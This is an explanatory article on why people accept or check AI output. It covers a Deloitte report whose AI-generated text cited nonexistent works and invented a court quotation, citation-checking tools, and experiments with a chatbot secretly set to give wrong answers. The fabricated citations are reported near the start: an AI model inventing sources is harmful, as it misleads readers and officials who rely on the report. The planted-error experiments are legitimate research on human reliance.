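Outside the courts, often nobody has a duty or an incentive to look up sources. In 2025 the Australian government published a report it had bought from the consulting firm Deloitte for about A$440,000. The report reviewed a computer system that helps penalise welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, saw that the report credited Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university, with a book that he had never heard of and whose title was outside her field.

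Rudge told the Associated Press that he found up to 20 errors. The report cited academic works that did not exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte agreed to refund part of the fee and produced a corrected version, in which it disclosed that it had used a language model.

Rudge knew what Crawford writes about, so the title alone made him suspicious. A civil servant without that knowledge would have had to look up every reference. Failing to find one would also have proved less than failing to find a case in the *Federal Reporter*, because a library catalogue may lack an obscure report and there is no numbered page where a checker could find something else in its place. The corrected report kept its recommendations. Other evidence may have supported them well, but replacing the references cannot establish that.

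### What automated checkers catch

The search for invented cases is now mostly automated. CourtListener's public search page handles one citation at a time, but Free Law Project also offers a service that lets programs check a whole brief. It compares the citations with more than 18 million in the database and flags those it cannot find. Charlotin has built his own checker, PelAIkan.

A program with the full text of a decision can also search it for a quotation. If the words are there, the quotation is real, though it may come from a dissent or describe an argument the court rejected.

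Commercial services called citators flag real decisions that later courts have overturned. These services require a subscription, but Free Law Project is building a free citator. To catch a valid decision that does not support the claim, Hicks recommends "a careful read of the cited case". A language model could do a first reading, but the lawyer would have to check that output too.

Checking the citations in an AI-written brief does not catch every mistake. Hicks cites tests by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client did not need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Every case cited in such a brief could be real, accurately quoted and relevant, and only a lawyer who knew the client's case would notice these mistakes.

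## Experiments with planted errors

The lawyers' excuses are weak evidence of how people decide whether to check. Researchers can observe the decision more directly by planting errors in AI output and seeing who accepts them. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three such experiments, with hypotheses registered in advance. The 1,372 participants solved reasoning puzzles, and most could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly set it to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly.

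### The ten-cent ball

The puzzles come from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which the psychologist Shane Frederick published in 2005. Each has a wrong answer that comes to mind at once. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the solver has to find the price of the ball.

Many people think of 10 cents. But if the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the total is $1.20. Writing b for the price of the ball in dollars, the total is

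b + (b + 1) = 2b + 1,

which equals 1.10 only when b is 0.05. The ball costs 5 cents.

An answer to the bat-and-ball problem can be checked in one line, because only the right prices both add up to $1.10 and differ by $1.00. The answer is therefore its own certificate, like the two factors of 8,633. A hasty checker may still test only the total, which is a consistency check that a wrong answer can pass. A $1.00 bat and a 10-cent ball add up to $1.10, but their prices differ by only 90 cents.

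In another of Frederick's puzzles, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days. The task is to find the day it covered half the lake. The tempting answer, day 24, is wrong because a lake half covered that day would be full on day 25.

### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave used seven puzzles, reworded so that people could not just recall a famous answer. The chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, was built into the survey. It had a hidden instruction, chosen at random for each puzzle, to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short justification either way. Participants could ask it anything or ignore it, and they typed their own final answers.

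In the first experiment, 121 people in a university laboratory had no chatbot and 238 did.

| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles answered correctly | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Puzzles on which people consulted it | | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Share of consulted answers they followed | | 92.7% | 79.8% |

These people accepted 93% of the chatbot's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. The ratio is about 1.2, the same as for the weaker check in the opening example, which gave the checker almost no information. People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people without it, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

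### 80%, 73% and the people who would have been wrong anyway

People cite two figures from this work, 80% and 73%, for the share of wrong answers that participants followed. The 80% comes from the first experiment alone. The 73% comes from pooling all three experiments with a small extra online sample. It is lower mainly because participants who received pay and feedback in the third experiment rejected wrong answers much more often.

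Both figures cover only the puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot. In the first experiment, people consulted it and followed its wrong answer on about 42% of all the puzzles it was set to answer incorrectly (0.528 × 0.798).

Neither figure is the share of people whom the chatbot misled. The planted answer was the one people tend to come up with on their own, so many who followed it would have given it anyway. Without a chatbot, people got 54% of the puzzles wrong. A wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by 14.3 points overall. If it affected only the 52.8% of puzzles on which people consulted it, the drop on those was 14.3 / 0.528, or about 27 points. So of every 80 wrong answers people followed, perhaps 27 replaced a right answer. This estimate assumes that the people who consulted the chatbot would otherwise have done as well as everyone else.

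The choice of wrong answers also affects how much a person should be reassured when a chatbot agrees with them. Someone who has already thought of 10 cents and then reads "10 cents" from a chatbot will probably feel surer, as though a second person had reached the same answer. Suppose a person's first guess is right 46% of the time and is otherwise the tempting wrong answer, while the chatbot gives each of these two answers half the time. Then the guess and the chatbot are both right on 23% of puzzles and both wrong on 27%. When they agree, the guess is right 46% of the time, the same as before the person asked. If wrong answers were instead spread evenly over ten values, and the person and the chatbot picked among them independently, a guess that matched the chatbot's answer would be right 89% of the time.

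A wrong expectation can therefore make an error harder to catch. In the bat-and-ball problem, a checker who knows that both conditions must hold can see that 10 cents is wrong, while one who vaguely feels that the ball costs about 10 cents is more likely to accept it.

### Belief bias

In 1983 Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard asked people whether conclusions followed logically from two premises. They were measuring belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. One argument was that no addictive things are inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive, therefore some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true, but it does not follow, because the premises could both be true even if cigarettes were the only addictive things. The table shows how often people accepted each type of argument.

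| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion follows | 89% | 56% |
| Conclusion does not follow | 71% | 10% |

People accepted valid arguments more often than invalid ones, by 46 points when the conclusion was unbelievable but only 18 points when it was believable. One explanation is that people look for flaws mainly in arguments whose conclusions they doubt. Feynman thought physicists had done this with measurements far from Millikan's. Chad Dube, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit disputed this explanation in 2010, arguing that people may be more willing to accept a believable conclusion even if they examine the argument just as closely. On either account, readers are more likely to accept a wrong answer if they find it believable.

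Shaw and Nave did not ask participants for a first guess, so their data cannot show how much of the effect comes from belief bias. They define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer without scrutiny, and count every wrong AI answer that a participant followed as an instance. But a participant who followed one may have ignored the puzzle, or may have thought about it and reached the same wrong answer. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) find this gap across the field in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*. Nearly all the studies they review measured whether people relied on AI output, but few measured whether people doubted it or tried to check it.

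### Pay, feedback and time limits

In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned $0.20 and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% for participants without pay or feedback. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92% compared with 88%), so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

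But wrong answers from the chatbot still harmed them at least as much. Everyone in this experiment solved one puzzle without the chatbot, which gives a baseline for each group.

| | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Difference | 11.7 points | 18.7 points |

Pay and feedback made people better at the puzzles with or without help. Because they would have solved more puzzles on their own, a wrong chatbot lowered their scores more. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the pay from that of the feedback, which let people see immediately when the chatbot had misled them. Few jobs provide such immediate feedback, and buyers of a credence good never get it.

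Lack of time mattered less than the lawyers' excuses might suggest. In the second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle cut people's accuracy without the chatbot from 47% to 33%, but they followed the chatbot's wrong answers about as often with the limit (72%) as without it (75%). People without a limit could take as long as they wanted to add up two prices, but they followed wrong answers nearly as often as right ones (75%, compared with 80%).

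### Questions that nobody could check

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Any colour has the form of a correct answer, so people who don't remember the turtle have nothing to check the AI's answer against. They can only trust it, guess or admit that they don't know. The researchers picked questions that their AI almost always got wrong.

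In the first of five experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. Across the groups with no money at stake, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with it got 9.2%. Confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 with AI in the one experiment that measured it. The AI must have led some people away from right answers, since otherwise the two groups would have answered about the same number of questions correctly.

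Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. At those rates, answering pays only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. In the experiment that reminded people of the payments before every question, those with AI consulted it somewhat less when money was at stake, and their share of right answers rose from 11% to 16%. They still declined only 8% of the time, so about 76% of their answers were wrong. They lost an average of 6 cents per question, whereas they would have lost nothing by declining every question.

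Marcoccia and colleagues did not test what happens when the AI is usually right. Readers can also learn little from their figures about the accuracy of leading models, several of which often got all but the hardest question right.

### Does it help to answer first?

A common remedy is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this on 19 veterinary radiologists. Each looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and recorded which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's findings from the start, and the other eight saw them only after recording their own. The correct answer is most certain for findings on which radiologists tend to agree, so the last two rows of the table cover those.

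| | AI's view from the start | Own view first |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy where the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy where the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

Radiologists who answered first resisted the AI's mistakes a little better, but they also ignored more of its good advice. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 initial judgements, about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI's. The AI alone was 94% accurate, which was more accurate than either group. If we take the last two rows at face value, answering first gains 4 points where the AI is wrong and loses 2 where it is right, so it helps overall only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. With 19 participants, these differences are imprecise, but they do not suggest that answering first would have improved the diagnoses.

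The order mattered most for findings on which radiologists often disagree, and made little difference for easier findings or those that needed urgent care. Fogliato and colleagues made these comparisons after seeing the results, but the patterns fit the idea that people rely on AI when they have no clear expectation of their own or when little is at stake.

In newer studies, people have sometimes changed their first answers more readily. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) made numerical estimates alone and then again with an AI's estimate in view. On average, they moved about halfway towards the AI's estimate. Some of the difference between the two studies may arise because a pathologist can adjust a number partway, whereas a radiologist has to either report a finding or not.

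*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports on 206 cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. The odds of switching to the AI's answer fell by 42% with each step up a five-point confidence scale, after adjusting for whether the person and the AI were right. More confident people were therefore more likely to keep their first answer, even when it was wrong. The analysis was exploratory and covered only 27 people.

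Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested a different remedy, asking people questions that make them think before they accept AI output. Their 214 participants reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or a set of irrelevant extra steps. One group had to identify an assumption behind the plan, another had to imagine a key step failing, and a third did both. A control group just clicked a button to proceed.

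People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty output less often than people who imagined a failure. But none of the three groups did significantly better than the control group. Participants found the question about failure more helpful, although the group that was asked it accepted the most faulty output.

Ghosh and colleagues recommend the question about assumptions, but in their statistical model, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, it was associated with roughly half the odds of accurate feedback compared with no question. People also did better on tasks with planted errors according to the model, but worse according to the raw figures. Both reversals would make sense if someone had coded the model's outcome backwards, so the result is doubtful evidence that the question does harm and no evidence that it helps. The questions prompted people to reflect but gave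 them no new information about what a good plan should contain, and people saw them only after reading the draft and judging whether it was ready.

### Expertise and errors on easy tasks

People who know a subject should have a better idea of what a correct answer looks like. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested whether this helps by giving tutors and ordinary online participants AI judgements about tutoring, some of them wrong. When the AI gave only a wrong label, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the other participants 75.5%. When it gave written reasons instead, the two groups did not differ significantly.

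People can also learn from an AI's record which of its answers to check. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI's ten attempts to draw diagrams. One, three or five attempts failed, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the AI on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

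People who had seen the AI fail once bid an average of 27 cents to use it, those who had seen three failures bid 24, and those who had seen five bid 21. If the AI had kept succeeding at the rate they had seen, using it would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents, respectively. Some caution made sense because participants had to write the instructions themselves and might write them badly. But between one failure and five, the value fell by 20 cents and the average bid by only 6, so people adjusted far less than the AI's record justified.

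Failures on easy diagrams lowered bids by only about a cent more than failures on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Anthis and colleagues had expected a larger effect, because a tool that fails at something simple is harder to predict. The participants apparently did not conclude, as people who judge AI by human standards might, that an AI that fails at easy tasks can't be trusted with anything difficult.

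### What people say about checking

Outside experiments, most people say they check AI output. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google survey of 1,503 Americans from May 2025, in which 70% said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they checked its output at least some of the time, and 13% said they always did.

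A quarter of the 890 people described comparing the output with other sources, such as a web search. Many of those who did not check said they trusted the AI or did not use it for anything important. One wrote, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step." This can be a sensible reason not to check under the model in which not checking is rational.

These answers do not contradict the behaviour of Shaw and Nave's participants, though the two are hard to reconcile. Someone who checks "sometimes" may still skip any particular answer, and people may overstate how careful they are. Another 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or conflicted with what they knew. Kelley and colleagues warn that such people may miss errors that are hard to spot. For example, they would check an answer of $5 for the price of the ball but accept an answer of 10 cents.

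Anthropic found a similar pattern in actual use when it analysed 9,830 conversations with Claude for its AI Fluency Index, published in February 2026. When Claude produced a finished-looking item, such as a document or a working app, users gave more detailed instructions than in other conversations but questioned the result less. They were 5.2 percentage points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to ask Claude to explain its reasoning.

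The differences are small, and polish may not be their cause, because people who want an app differ from people who want an explanation. The conversations with Claude also leave out any checking that users did elsewhere, such as running a program to see if it works.

### From puzzles to work

An experiment with planted errors shows how people respond to errors the researchers chose. Current AI would rarely make the ones that Shaw and Nave planted. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) reports that a model called Jev chose the right answer to nine puzzles of this kind in all 500 attempts at each. Real errors tend to occur in longer, less familiar work, where readers may not have a tempting wrong answer in mind but may also be unable to check the output with a single line of working.

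People at work may also know more and care more than someone solving puzzles for a small payment. The experienced developers in METR's trial rejected most of the AI's suggestions for code they knew well. But the lawyers who filed invented cases had professional duties and an easy way to check the cases, so responsibility alone does not make people check. The puzzles are probably most informative about people like these lawyers, who could check an answer in seconds and have no particular reason to suspect it.

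Shaw and Nave acknowledge that following an AI can be reasonable. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), an account of their research for managers, gives the example of well-defined tasks on which AI is more accurate than people. In the first experiment, the chatbot was wrong half the time, but people with it still got about 51% of the puzzles right, compared with 46% for people without it. Accuracy rose by 25.2 percentage points when the chatbot was right and fell by 14.3 when it was wrong. If people kept using it the same way, it would raise their overall accuracy whenever it was right more than 14.3 / (25.2 + 14.3), or 36%, of the time.

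Whether a check is worthwhile depends partly on how often the chatbot is wrong. Suppose that adding up the prices takes five seconds, that a person who catches a wrong answer then finds the right one, and that a right answer earns 20 cents, as in the third experiment. If the chatbot is wrong half the time, checking earns an average of 10 cents per puzzle, or $72 an hour. If it is wrong once in a thousand puzzles, checking earns 14 cents an hour, and almost anyone would be right to skip it.

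Participants did not know which kind of chatbot they had, and many probably assumed it was as reliable as the ones they used at home. If a chatbot is wrong half the time, the chance that its first five answers are all right is 1 in 32. Participants with such a chatbot would almost certainly have found an error by checking those five answers, which would have taken 25 seconds of arithmetic.
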